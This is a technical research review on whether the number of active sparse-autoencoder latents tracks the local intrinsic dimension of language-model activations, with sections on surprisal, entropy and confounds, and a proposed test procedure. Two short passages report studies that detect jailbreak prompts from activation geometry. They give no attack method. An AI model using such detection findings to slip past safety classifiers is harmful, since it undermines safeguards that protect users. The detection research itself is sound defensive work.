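Quemy reran their test on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens. At small radii, removing the shortest vectors cut the median dimension from 507 to 41, and the share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82% to zero. At large radii, the median changed only from 46 to 57. So the very high dimensions in GPT-2 came from the short vectors. These vectors may also explain why Robinson, Dey and Sweet found a median dimension of 16 for GPT-2 tokens containing a digit and 498 for all other tokens. Quemy did not retest that difference, and a smaller one may well remain after the short vectors are removed.

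The formal evidence against a single smooth surface held up better. Robinson and colleagues tested whether the slope of a token's volume curve changes abruptly, which it should not do on a smooth surface without edges or strong curvature. They rejected the hypothesis of no abrupt change for 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens and for between 33 and 54 tokens in each of the other models. The smallest p-value in each model is below 0.01 even when multiplied by the number of tokens.

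They also tested a looser hypothesis that allows the slope to fall as the radius grows, as it would for a surface thickened by noise. The test rejected this hypothesis 19 times for GPT-2, three times for Mistral 7B, once for Llemma 7B and never for Pythia 6.9B. In Quemy's rerun, the number of rejected tokens fell only from three to two. The irregular tokens therefore seem to be real but rare, and either strong curvature or a change of dimension could explain them.

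There is some evidence that the dimension at larger radii is more relevant to the model's behaviour. Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025), in *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, gave Llemma 7B each token as a prompt and recorded the three highest probabilities at each of 30 positions in the response. They estimated each token's local dimension from these 90 numbers alone. The results were close to the large-radius dimension of the embedding table, which is typically between 5 and 10, and far from the small-radius dimension. Robinson et al. suggest that the small-radius dimension mostly reflects noise and model uncertainty. If the same is true of activations, the estimate from the nearest neighbours may be the wrong one to compare with the active count, so this is another reason to report several values of $k$.

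These results measure the local dimension of input embeddings, not of activations. Each vocabulary entry has one input embedding and therefore one local dimension, but its number of active latents in a later layer can differ at every occurrence. Variation across the embedding table could explain at most why some words have higher counts than others, not why the same word might have 30 active latents in one sentence and 80 in the next.

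Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities in the table can persist into a model's output under certain conditions, but their proof does not give the dimension around any particular activation. That dimension changes considerably between layers. In all six models studied in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, the intrinsic dimension rose from a moderate value at layer 0 to a peak in the middle layers. So although a middle layer avoids the late rise in dense latents, its dimension may be the hardest to estimate.

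## How surprisal relates to each quantity

If surprising tokens tend to have both more active latents and a higher local dimension, surprisal alone could make the two measures correlate. Several studies are relevant, but most measure whole texts rather than tokens, and they do not all define surprise the same way.

### Three numbers at one position

Take the sentence "She ordered a coffee and a harpoon." A model's values, in bits, might look like this:

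| Activation at | Surprisal of the token just read | Entropy of the prediction | Surprisal of the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| the second "a" | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| "harpoon" | 18 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The second "a" was easy to predict, but many words could follow it, and the one that does is very improbable. "Harpoon" was hard to predict, but the next token is almost certainly a full stop. When a study reports a correlation with "surprisal", the term could refer to the left column or the right one.

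The surprisal of the next token is the least useful of the three. The activation at the second "a" would be exactly the same if the next word were "biscuit", so its active count and local dimension can be related to the next token only through the prediction. If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average surprisal of the next token equals the entropy $H_t$. For any measure $f$ that depends only on the activation, it follows that

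$$\operatorname{corr}(f,\, s_{t+1}) = \operatorname{corr}(f,\, H_t)\,\frac{\operatorname{sd}(H_t)}{\operatorname{sd}(s_{t+1})}$$

where sd is the standard deviation across tokens. If entropy has a standard deviation of 2 bits and next-token surprisal one of 4 bits, a correlation of 0.4 with entropy becomes 0.2 with surprisal. The two numbers worth recording at each position are therefore the surprisal of the token just read and the entropy of the prediction.

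These two are distinct but causally linked. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the experimenters gave Llama-3.1-70B a fixed context, appended one token of surprisal $S$, and compared the entropy of the next prediction, $H'$, with the entropy before, $H$. By choosing likely and unlikely tokens in turn, they found an approximately linear relation:

$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

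On ordinary web text, $\beta$ was near zero, so entropy rose after a token that was more surprising than expected and fell after one that was less surprising than expected. "Harpoon" is an exception to this average trend. In chat format, $\beta$ was strongly negative, and entropy fell even after tokens that were exactly as surprising as expected. The paper also found directions in the model's activations that represent the surprisal of the incoming token. Pushing activations along these directions towards higher surprisal raised the output entropy.

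A measure that follows only one of the two numbers will therefore probably correlate somewhat with the other. Entropy also varies with the choice of text. The median was 0.02 nats (0.03 bits) when the chat version of the model processed its own replies, compared with 1.74 nats (2.5 bits) on web text. A model's own chat replies are poor material for studying uncertainty because most of their tokens have so little of it.

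An activation can represent surprisal without having more active latents when surprisal is high. When the experimenters averaged the activations at each level of surprisal, the averages formed a one-dimensional curve. If SAE latents tile that curve as they tile the character-count curve described earlier, two or three latents are active at low surprisal and two or three others at high surprisal. Similarly, the pair of dense latents that Sun and colleagues found tracks output entropy through its combined strength, not through the number of active latents.

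Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that every analysis of surprisal should state its unit. They write about human reading, where the unit is usually the word but the model assigns probabilities to tokens. The token is the right unit here because each token has its own activation, but a very surprising word can then contain a very predictable token. If the model splits "harpoon" into "har" and "poon", for example, the surprisals might be 17.5 bits and 0.5 bits.

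### Dimension rises with surprisal across texts

The best evidence on dimension and surprisal comes from Viswanathan and colleagues. They ran 2,244 texts of 1,024 tokens each from the Pile, a collection drawn from 22 sources, through the 32-layer models Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Pythia 6.9B and OPT 6.7B. At each layer, they used GRIDE to estimate a single intrinsic dimension for each text's cloud of token activations, then correlated the logarithm of that dimension with the text's average surprisal.

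The correlation was positive in all four models, from the early layers onward. It also appeared in Llama when Viswanathan and colleagues replaced GRIDE with TLE or ESS, and it was weaker when GRIDE used only the two nearest neighbours. They attribute its presence in early layers, before the model makes its final prediction, to the fact that texts with a high dimension in one layer tend to have a high dimension in the last layer too, with a correlation above 0.6.

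They also compared their results for OPT with earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who built each cloud from the last tokens of many texts and so had one dimension per dataset:

| What each dimension describes | Estimator | Spearman correlation with surprisal | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset's last tokens | ESS | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| A dataset's last tokens | TwoNN | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| A dataset's last tokens, several models pooled | Larger neighbourhoods | −0.46 | 0.09 |
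| All tokens of one text | TwoNN | 0.69 | < 0.01 |
| All tokens of one text | GRIDE, up to the 8th neighbour | 0.73 | < 0.01 |

The correlations across texts are strong, while those across datasets do not even agree on the sign.

Pedashenko and colleagues found almost no correlation between a text's dimension and the model's loss after controlling for length. Length cannot explain the result of Viswanathan and colleagues, because all their texts had the same number of tokens, but genre might. The Pile includes very different kinds of writing, and if some kinds are both harder to predict and higher in dimension, there would be a correlation across the whole collection even if there were none within a genre. The published correlations pool all the sources, so we can't tell from them whether genre explains the result.

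An experiment that changes the text directly gives better evidence that genre does not fully explain the link between surprisal and intrinsic dimension. Viswanathan and colleagues replaced between 10% and 100% of the words in Wikipedia texts with random ones, keeping the rest in place. Replacing 10% of the words visibly raised the dimension, and in most layers it levelled off once around 40% to 60% were replaced. Average surprisal presumably keeps rising beyond that point, as more of the text becomes random. If so, dimension responds to disruption of the text but is not simply proportional to surprisal.

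### The softmax explanation

Viswanathan and colleagues explain the correlation by following the last layer's activations to the output. The model first turns each activation into logits, one score for each vocabulary entry. This step is linear, so it should roughly preserve the activations' dimension, and in their data the logarithms of the activations' and logits' dimensions correlated at 0.98. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. In Llama, the logarithm of the logits' dimension correlated at 0.6 with the average entropy of those probabilities. Finally, average entropy is close to average surprisal over a text of 1,024 tokens.

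Most of the argument rests on the link between dimension and entropy, which they support with a toy model. Suppose only $K$ words are ever possible, and every way of dividing the probability among them is equally likely. The probabilities must sum to 1, so they can vary in $K-1$ independent ways. The expected entropy in bits is

$$\frac{1}{\ln 2}\sum_{k=2}^{K}\frac{1}{k}$$

which grows roughly as the logarithm of $K$. With 11 possible words, the dimension is 10 and the expected entropy is 2.9 bits. With 21 words, the dimension is 20 and the expected entropy is 3.8 bits.

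In this model, the number of possible words sets both quantities, so they have to rise together. With real logits, they don't have to. Doubling every logit would double all the distances, which would leave the dimension of the cloud unchanged, but it would also make the language model more confident and lower the entropy. Two texts could therefore have the same dimension and very different entropies. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that there is still no general proof for realistic logits.

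One of their own results also fits this explanation badly. They used a tuned lens, a trained linear map that produces a provisional next-token prediction from an earlier layer's activations. If dimension and uncertainty are linked in general, a text's dimension at a layer should correlate with the entropy of that layer's provisional predictions. This held in GPT-2, and in Pythia from the middle layers onward. But in Llama the correlation was about −0.5 around layer 20 and became positive only in the late layers. At layer 20, Llama texts with a higher dimension tended to have higher surprisal at the output but more confident provisional predictions. They don't explain this result, but it suggests that the softmax argument applies to the last few layers. The SAEs most suitable for the comparison come from middle layers.

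### Why tokens may behave differently from texts

A correlation between texts does not imply one between tokens. Suppose that a contract and a chat log have three tokens each:

| Text | Surprisal of its tokens | Local dimension of its tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | 1, 2, 3 | 9, 8, 7 |
| Chat log | 4, 5, 6 | 13, 12, 11 |

The chat log has higher average surprisal (5 against 2) and higher average dimension (12 against 8), so the correlation between the texts is positive. But within each text, dimension falls as surprisal rises, with a correlation of exactly −1. Pooling all six tokens gives a correlation of 0.63, so the negative relationship shows up only when the correlation is computed within each text.

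The toy model behind the softmax explanation has the same property. With 11 possible words, nearly every prediction has a local dimension of 10, but its entropy can range from almost zero, when one word has nearly all the probability, to 3.5 bits, when all the words are equally likely. Entropy and local dimension are therefore correlated only when we compare texts with different numbers of possible words.

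Averaging over a text also hides whether the surprisal of the next token or that of the token just read matters. Each token is the next token at one position and the token just read at the following position, so the two averages are almost the same. Averaging also removes most of the noise in the dimension estimates, so even if the relation holds across individual tokens, the correlation will probably be much weaker than 0.7.

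Viswanathan and colleagues could easily extend their work by correlating each token's TLE and ESS estimates with its surprisal before averaging them, although each token's neighbours would come only from the same text.

### Shuffling and the choice of cloud

The relationship between surprisal and intrinsic dimension could even change sign depending on whether a token's neighbours come from the same text or are the last tokens of other texts. Shuffling a text makes it much harder to predict while leaving its words unchanged. When Viswanathan and colleagues shuffled a text in smaller and smaller blocks, down to single tokens, the peak in the dimension of its tokens rose. They confirmed that shuffling lowers the dimension of last tokens from many texts by taking a 20-token passage from each of the 2,244 texts and comparing the last activations of the intact and shuffled passages.

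The paper's explanations for the two results conflict. For whole texts, it suggests that tokens with related meanings have a lower dimension, so shuffling raises the dimension by making the tokens less related. For last tokens, it suggests that shuffling lowers the dimension because the tokens are less likely to have related meanings. For both explanations to hold, the two cases must differ in some other way.

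The earlier conjecture, that shuffling makes the tokens of one text less alike but whole texts more alike, avoids this conflict. The tokens of an intact text share a topic and style, while the last tokens of 2,244 intact passages each follow a different topic, style and unfinished thought. The conjecture also fits the estimates, which are around 10 for the tokens of one text and around 40 for last tokens.

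In the token-by-token comparison, neighbours come from a sample of the whole corpus, so most belong to other texts, as in the studies of last tokens. We therefore cannot assume that local dimension will rise with surprisal in this comparison, even though the two have a strong positive correlation across texts.

### Wrong answers and local dimension

Earlier work on truthfulness did estimate a local dimension for single tokens with neighbours from other texts. In *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024) had Llama-2 answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. They took the activation at the last token of each answer, in a middle layer, and applied the Levina–Bickel estimate with 500 neighbours taken from other answers. Wrong answers had a higher dimension on average. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge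 questions, the estimates were 12.4 for wrong answers and 9.4 for right ones.

A refined version of the dimension estimate separated wrong answers from right ones better than uncertainty did. In pairs of one wrong and one right answer from the 7-billion-parameter model, the wrong answer had the higher dimension about 75% of the time, averaged over the four datasets. The best uncertainty measure, which samples ten answers and checks how far their meanings differ, was higher for the wrong answer 69% of the time. The gap was smaller with the 13-billion-parameter model, at 76% for dimension and 74% for uncertainty.

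If wrong answers tend to be ones the model was unsure of, this result is consistent with higher dimension at higher uncertainty. But Yin and colleagues did not correlate dimension with token surprisal or entropy, and it isn't clear that they measured local dimension. Their method worked better with more neighbours, and best when these included nearly the whole dataset. An estimate from nearly all the points is no longer local, and it is higher for unusual points. If we add 1 to all five distances in the earlier Levina–Bickel example, as if the point had moved away from its neighbours, the uncorrected estimate rises from 8.8 to 18.4. Wrong answers may therefore have higher estimates simply because their activations are unusual.

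For a few answers, they list the estimated dimension at each token. When the model wrongly answered "John Cusack" to a question about the Flint films, the estimates were 7.5, 8.6, 13.3 and 5.1. So even within a short name, the dimension can rise by more than half from one token to the next and then fall by more than half. An average over the text would hide these changes.

Whether dimension rises or falls with correctness also depends on whether we compare answers or training checkpoints. Among one model's answers, wrong ones tended to have a higher dimension. But when Yin and colleagues trained the model further to follow instructions, average dimension and accuracy rose together, and both dipped at some checkpoints.

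Viswanathan and colleagues later used dimension in a similar way, to detect malicious prompts. On prompts of 500 to 1,000 tokens, a linear classifier that used a prompt's dimension at every layer of Llama was 90% to 94% accurate, depending on the dataset. On one dataset of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), it reached 92%, while a classifier that used the entropy of the provisional predictions reached 65%. On shorter prompts from the same dataset, entropy did better, with 88% to 98% accuracy compared with 59% to 68% for dimension. The dimension estimates are worse for short prompts, which explains part of the reversal. Still, if dimension were just another measure of entropy, the two classifiers should not differ this much.

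### Typos and the number of latents

There is less evidence on active latents. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2 model on children's stories without typos, then trained ReLU SAEs on its activations. They chose ReLU SAEs so that the number of active latents could vary. When they put a typo into every word of a story, the layer 6 SAE had nearly 30% more active latents.

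That figure counts the distinct latents used anywhere in the text, not the latents active on each token. Suppose a text has 100 tokens with 20 active latents each. If every token activates the same 20, the text uses 20 distinct latents, and if no two tokens share a latent, it uses 2,000. The active count per token is 20 in both cases. Typos plausibly make the sets of active latents more varied, because "the" can also appear as "teh", "hte" or "rhe". The number of distinct latents could then rise by 30% with no change in the average active count.

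The extra latents in the small model can't come from extra tokens, because its tokens are single characters and the typos preserve a word's length. Suresh and colleagues also found more latents in Llama 3.1 8B when they added typos to exam questions, with a rise of about 10% on one benchmark when three quarters of the words had a typo. But Llama's tokens are pieces of words, so a misspelled word often breaks into more tokens than the correct one, and more tokens can activate more latents even if each token is ordinary.

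They report active counts for individual tokens only for the last token of each of 9,938 jailbreak prompts. Llama had more active latents on that token when the jailbreak succeeded than when it failed, but jailbreak success doesn't measure how surprising the token is.

The nearest they come to a correlation with uncertainty uses an "energy score" rather than the active count:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

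Here $s$ is the SAE's median reconstruction error on its training data and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which latent $i$ is active. The score is high when the reconstruction is poor or when rare latents are strongly active. Its correlation with entropy was only 0.09 across a mixture of clean texts and texts with typos in 20% of words, and 0.43 when the corrupted texts had typos in 80% of words. Both samples mix clean and corrupted texts, so anything that raises both the score and entropy in corrupted texts adds to the correlation, as in the example of the contract and the chat log. These results are weak evidence that the score is linked to entropy among ordinary texts, and even weaker evidence that the active count is.

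### Why harder questions can give sparser vectors

Jin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* that harder inputs produce sparser activations, which seems to contradict the typo result. They studied the last layer's activation at the last token of a prompt, mainly in Qwen2.5 models. They made the task harder by using more difficult mathematics problems, adding wrong options to multiple-choice questions, supplying a context that contradicted what the model had learned, and lengthening the context from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. Each time, the activations became sparser on average.

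But they measured sparsity in the vector's own coordinates, not in SAE latents. Their main measure is the share of the vector's squared length that comes from the largest 5% or 10% of coordinates. They also report an "effective rank", but they compute it from a single vector, so it also measures how evenly the length is spread across the coordinates, not the effective rank of a point cloud.

Sparsity in coordinates and sparsity in latents can move in opposite directions. Suppose that activations have four coordinates and that two of the SAE's decoder directions are

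$$d_1 = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5), \qquad d_2 = (0.5,\ 0.5,\ -0.5,\ -0.5)$$

An activation equal to $d_1$ has one active latent and spreads evenly over all four coordinates. The activation $d_1 + d_2 = (1, 1, 0, 0)$ has two active latents but only two nonzero coordinates, so the share of squared length in the two largest coordinates rises from 50% to 100%. Harder inputs could therefore activate more latents and still produce sparser vectors. Rotating all the activations would change their coordinates but not their local dimensions, and an SAE rotated with them would have the same active counts.

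Difficulty is also different from surprisal. In one experiment, Jin and colleagues ended each of 10,000 mathematics problems with the same request for a final answer, so the last token was about equally predictable whether the problem was easy or hard. Any connection with surprisal has to involve the entropy of the next-token prediction, which they did not correlate with sparsity.

Even for coordinates, the result may not extend to single tokens in a middle layer. Jin and colleagues describe it as a trend across datasets that may not be obvious in individual examples. They report correlations above 0.89 between sparsity and difficulty on MATH-500, but the benchmark has only five difficulty levels, and a correlation across five averages is weak evidence about individual problems. The trend was clearest in the last layer and weaker and less consistent in earlier layers.

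### What to expect for single tokens

No published study appears to report how a token's active count correlates with its surprisal or with the entropy of the prediction. The best reason to expect a positive correlation comes from a different kind of compression. *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor* (2026) replaces each segment of text with a variable number of learned tokens. Among segments of equal length, those with higher surprisal received more learned tokens, with a correlation of 0.54 on Wikipedia and 0.49 on HotpotQA, a set of questions with supporting passages.

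That system has to store the text itself, and unpredictable text takes more space. An SAE only has to reconstruct an activation, and a language model need not keep everything about a surprising token in that token's activation. The analogy therefore supports a correlation only if surprising tokens produce more complicated activations, which is the question at issue.

A surprising token might raise the reconstruction error instead of the active count. Suresh and colleagues point out that an SAE can respond to an unusual input with more active latents, a worse reconstruction, or both. A rare token may have few latents of its own because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training data. If its activation then passes few thresholds, the active count will be low and the error high. A near-zero or negative correlation between active count and surprisal would therefore be hard to interpret without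 the reconstruction error for each token.

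## Running the comparison and ruling out shared causes

### The closest direct measurement

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) comes closest to measuring the link directly, but it compares layers rather than tokens. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each layer, they estimated the intrinsic dimension and curvature of the activations and measured how quickly an SAE's error falls as its dictionary gets wider. If the error is proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$ for a dictionary of $n$ latents, $\alpha$ is the layer's width exponent. With an exponent of 0.15, doubling the dictionary lowers the error by about 10%.

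At an average L0 of 50, wider dictionaries helped less in layers with higher dimension and curvature. Across the 42 layers of the 9B model, dimension alone explained 81% of the variance in the exponent, and one measure of curvature explained 93%. Dimension and curvature rise together in these models, so Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 synthetic shapes in which the two varied independently. Among shapes with at least seven dimensions, dimension explained 82% of the variance in how fast the error fell, and curvature explained 9%. Curvature mattered more for the error that remained with the widest dictionary, explaining 51% of the variance, compared with 23% for dimension.

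Zaher and colleagues compared layers at the same average count, so the count could not vary with the dimension. Their result instead suggests that when the count is fixed, extra dimensions make activations harder to reconstruct. If this also holds for single tokens, then among tokens with equal active counts, those with higher local dimension should have larger reconstruction errors. They computed a count for every token and a nearest-neighbour dimension for every activation, but they used separate documents for the two measures and averaged both over each layer. Their code is public, so comparing the measures token by token would be a fairly small extension of their work.

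*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compares nearest-neighbour dimensions by latent. It separates latents that respond to one word and its variants, such as "comment" and "commented", from latents that respond to several unrelated things. In layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, the dimensions were about 60 for the single-word latents and 118 for the others. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about 107 and 180. Estimates this high from only 10 neighbours are unreliable as absolute values. The difference would also appear if more varied tokens simply gave higher estimates, and the comparison doesn't measure how many latents are active on a token.

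### The procedure

Layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is a good place to start. It is a middle layer, and Gemma Scope has more dictionary widths there than at most layers, with several average L0 values.

The next step is to split the documents into two groups, one for the point cloud and one for the tokens to test. For example, the cloud could contain a million activations, with 50 from each of 20,000 documents, and the test set could contain 100 tokens from each of 1,000 documents. Zaher and colleagues used separate documents for geometry and error so that quirks of particular tokens could not affect both. In a token-by-token test, the count and the local dimension must come from the same token, but its neighbours can come from other documents. A cloud of this size takes about 9 gigabytes, and one GPU can compute all the distances exactly.

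One pass of the model over the test documents gives each token's activation, its surprisal and the entropy of the next-token prediction. The SAE gives the raw count of active latents, the count without dense latents, and the energy-weighted count $E$. The corrected Levina–Bickel formula gives the local dimension for $k = 20$, $50$, $100$ and $200$.

Four values of $k$, three counts and five SAEs already give 60 correlations, and the highest will probably overstate the link, so it is best to choose the main comparison in advance. A reasonable choice is the Spearman (rank) correlation between the raw count and the local dimension at $k = 50$. The same calculation gives the correlation of each measure with surprisal and with entropy.

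The interval around the correlation has to allow for similarity between tokens of the same document. Lubana and colleagues found that up to about 80% of the variance in an activation lies in directions spanned by the activations of the preceding 100 tokens. Suppose that differences between documents account for 30% of the variance in both measures. With 100 tokens per document, the variance of a near-zero correlation is then larger by a factor of about

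$$1 + 99 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \approx 9.9$$

The 100,000 test tokens give only about as much information as 10,000 independent ones. A bootstrap over documents accounts for this without a correction formula. Each repetition draws 1,000 documents at random with replacement, keeps all the test tokens from each, and recomputes the correlation. The middle 95% of the results from a few thousand repetitions form the confidence interval.

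This interval applies to one point cloud, one SAE and one layer, so the whole test needs repeating with a second cloud, with other widths and values of average L0, and with at least two SAEs that differ only in their random seed. Early, middle and late layers are a better choice than three adjacent ones, because results from neighbouring layers are not independent. In Zaher and colleagues' data, the width exponents of adjacent layers had a correlation of 0.96 in the 2B model and 0.99 in the 9B model.

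### How noise weakens the correlation

Random errors in either measure pull the observed correlation towards zero. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of its variance that comes from real differences between tokens. If the errors are independent of each other and of the true values, then

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of count} \times \text{reliability of LID}}$$

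The formula is exact for ordinary (Pearson) correlations and a fair approximation for rank correlations.

Suppose the true local dimensions have a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 3, so their variance is 9. With $k = 20$, the error variance for a token of dimension $m$ is $m^2/17$. The average of $m^2$ is $12^2 + 3^2 = 153$, so the average error variance is also about 9. The reliability is then $9/(9+9) = 0.5$. If the count has no random error, a true correlation of 0.6 appears as $0.6 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 0.42.

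The table shows how much a larger neighbourhood helps. The last column assumes that the count has a reliability of 0.8.

| $k$ | Reliability of LID | A true 0.6 appears as | With a noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

Reliability also depends on how much the true dimension varies across tokens. If its standard deviation were 1.5 instead of 3, the reliability at $k = 20$ would be only 0.21, and a true correlation of 0.6 would appear as 0.27.

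We can measure the reliability of the dimension estimates by splitting the cloud into two random halves and estimating every test token's dimension once in each. The correlation between the two sets of estimates is roughly the reliability of either set. Halving the cloud moves the neighbours only about 6% further away in 12 dimensions, so the estimates remain comparable. We can measure the reliability of the count by correlating the counts from SAEs with different seeds. Dividing the observed correlation between count and dimension by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities gives a corrected value, which is trustworthy only when both reliabilities are fairly high. If their product is 0.1, the correction roughly triples the observed correlation, including any part of it that comes from a shared cause.

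Estimates from two halves of a cloud can also agree because they share the same bias. Using a different estimator partly checks for this. Pedashenko and colleagues compared four estimators on whole texts, using activations from three models, and every pair of results had a correlation above 0.45. The estimators agree to some extent, but two of them could still rank many texts differently, and estimates for single tokens are noisier than those for whole texts.

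### Separating a link from a shared cause

Noise hides a correlation, but a shared cause can create one. If rare words have both high counts and high local dimensions, for example, the two measures will correlate even if they are unrelated among occurrences of the same word. A partial correlation estimates what remains once we take such a cause into account. For a count $C$, a dimension $L$ and a suspected cause $Z$, it is

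$$r_{CL \cdot Z} = \frac{r_{CL} - r_{CZ}\,r_{LZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{CZ}^2)(1-r_{LZ}^2)}}$$

If the count and the dimension correlate at 0.42, and each correlates at 0.5 with word rarity, the partial correlation controlling for rarity is $(0.42 - 0.25)/0.75$, or about 0.23. The formula assumes linear relations, and converting the values to ranks only partly ensures this. Sorting tokens into narrow bands of rarity and computing the correlation within each band avoids that assumption.

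Surprisal needs more care than the causes below, because if unexpected tokens really do produce more complex activations, surprisal is the reason for the complexity and not a nuisance variable. Both the raw correlation and the partial correlation controlling for surprisal are worth reporting, since the partial correlation shows whether the count and the dimension agree beyond what surprisal predicts.

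### Token frequency and genre

Pedashenko and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ruppik and colleagues that common tokens have neighbourhoods of low local dimension, while rare or specialised terms have higher ones. Token frequency may also affect the number of active latents, though the direction is unclear. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares latents that recur when the SAE is retrained from another seed with latents that don't. The unstable latents were active less often, and their descriptions more often involved surface patterns such as substrings, capital letters and punctuation. Counts on rare strings may therefore be less reproducible than counts on ordinary words.

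The cleanest control is to compare occurrences of the same word. A researcher could collect 500 occurrences of each of 50 words, compute the correlation separately for each word, and average the results. This holds constant the word's frequency and everything else about its identity. If the pooled correlation is 0.4 but the average within words is 0.05, the two measures agree about which words are complex but not about which occurrences of a given word are. Rare words don't occur often enough for this method, so the logarithm of corpus frequency has to serve as $Z$ for them.

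Genre can have the same effect at the level of documents. Pedashenko and colleagues found mean dimensions of 7.5 to 8 for scientific texts and 9 to 10.5 for essays, opinion and stories. They also summed the strength of individual Gemma Scope latents over each text and correlated the sums with the text's dimension. Some latents for formal, academic prose had correlations between −0.3 and −0.36. So knowing which latents are active helps predict a text's dimension, even without knowing how many are active. Ranking tokens within each document removes any correlation that comes from genre.

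### Local density

A token whose activation has few close neighbours may get a high dimension estimate simply because it is an outlier, like the wrong answers that Yin and colleagues studied. It may also have an unusual number of active latents, because the SAE saw few similar activations in training. We can detect this by correlating both measures with $T_k$, the distance to the $k$-th neighbour. We can also repeat the test after deleting a random half of the cloud, which should noticeably change a correlation that depends on density.

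Controlling for $T_k$, the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour, also removes some of the real variation in dimension, because this distance depends on dimension as well as density. Suppose that a million activations fill a ball of radius 1 evenly. The 50th neighbour of a token at the centre is about 0.29 away if the ball has 8 dimensions and 0.54 away if it has 16. The result is therefore ambiguous if the correlation vanishes under this control, though a correlation that survives is good evidence for a link.

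### Activation length

Longer activation vectors tend to push more latents past their thresholds, which raises the count of active latents. Quemy's data for GPT-2's embedding table show that length can inflate the dimension estimate too. Among the longest quarter of the vectors, 54% had an estimated dimension above 300, compared with 4% of the shortest quarter. If activations behave the same way, length raises both measures and creates a spurious positive correlation between them.

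Word frequency can't replace vector length as a control. In seven of the tables Quemy studied, more frequent tokens had longer vectors, but in GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro they had shorter ones.

The usual remedy, rescaling every activation to the same length, can fail when many near-zero vectors point in the same direction. The embedding table of GLM-4.7 has 485 such vectors, and rescaling them produced a single dense spot that supplied all the nearest neighbours of the tokens around it. To check for this, we can count how often each activation appears as another activation's neighbour. A few activations that appear thousands of times are a warning sign. It is also sensible to run the comparison without rescaling, dropping the longest and shortest 5% of activations instead, as Zaher and colleagues did.

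### Reconstruction error

An SAE that reconstructs a token badly may have missed some components that the count of active latents should include. If the badly reconstructed tokens are the ones with high local dimension, their counts will be too low, and a real link between count and dimension will look weak. Reconstruction error could also strengthen the correlation if difficult tokens have both more active latents and more variation that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

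In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025) studied this error token by token in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations. They trained a linear probe to predict the squared length of the error from the activation. The probe explained between 70% and 95% of the variance for nearly all the SAEs, with lower values in the first and last few layers. So the size of the error depends mostly on the activation rather than on random noise, and the attenuation formula does not account for this dependence.

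A wider dictionary does not solve the problem. Engels and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents and found that the larger ones mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly as the smaller ones did. Repeating the test across widths can therefore give the same misleading result each time.

The active count is a poor substitute for measuring the error directly. In an appendix to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, the active count, the token's identity, the activation's length and the model's loss each predicted the size of the error much worse than the full activation did, except that token identity did better in the first few layers. The test should therefore record each token's squared error divided by the squared length of its activation. Zaher and colleagues found that a small share of tokens have ratios extreme enough to dominate an ordinary average,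 so ranks or logarithms are safer.

Comparing the correlation among well-reconstructed tokens with the correlation among the rest shows how much reconstruction error affects it. The rank bound should also hold best for the well-reconstructed tokens. But these may be mostly simple tokens with a narrower range of local dimensions, which would lower the correlation even if reconstruction error had no effect.

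### Position in the text

Position is a plausible shared cause because later tokens have more context behind them. Lubana and colleagues measured the dimension of activations at a fixed position across many texts. At position $t$, they took the activations from $M$ texts and formed the matrix $G_t$ of dot products between every pair. Their U-statistic is

$$U(t) = \frac{M^2 - M}{\lVert G_t \rVert_F^2 - M}$$

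where $\lVert G_t \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries. If the activations have length 1, each of the $M$ diagonal entries is 1, so subtracting $M$ leaves only the pairs of different texts. The statistic is therefore 1 divided by the average squared cosine similarity between two texts at that position. An average of 0.02 gives a value of 50. If the activations point evenly in all directions of a $D$-dimensional space, the average is $1/D$ and the statistic is $D$.

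In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, the statistic rose steadily with position. It stayed nearly constant when Lubana and colleagues shuffled the activations of each text across positions, so the rise depends on position.

But the U-statistic estimates the effective rank across texts, not local intrinsic dimension. It uses every pair of texts, whether or not their activations are neighbours. Suppose the activations at some position lie on 30 short curves that point away from the origin in perpendicular directions, with equally many texts on each. The statistic is about 30, although the local dimension is 1. As texts go on, their topics diverge, which could raise the effective rank without changing any token's neighbourhood. The statistic also doesn't subtract the average activation, so it rises if a component common to all texts fades at later positions, even if the variation around the average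 stays the same.

We therefore don't yet know whether local dimension rises with position, but we can check this with the data from the test. Engels and colleagues discarded the first 200 tokens of each text because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily, and it makes sense to do the same here. Computing the correlation within bands of about 100 positions then removes most of the remaining effect of position. If the number of active latents and the local dimension both rise along the text but don't correlate within the bands, position explains their overall correlation.

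### Synthetic data with a known answer

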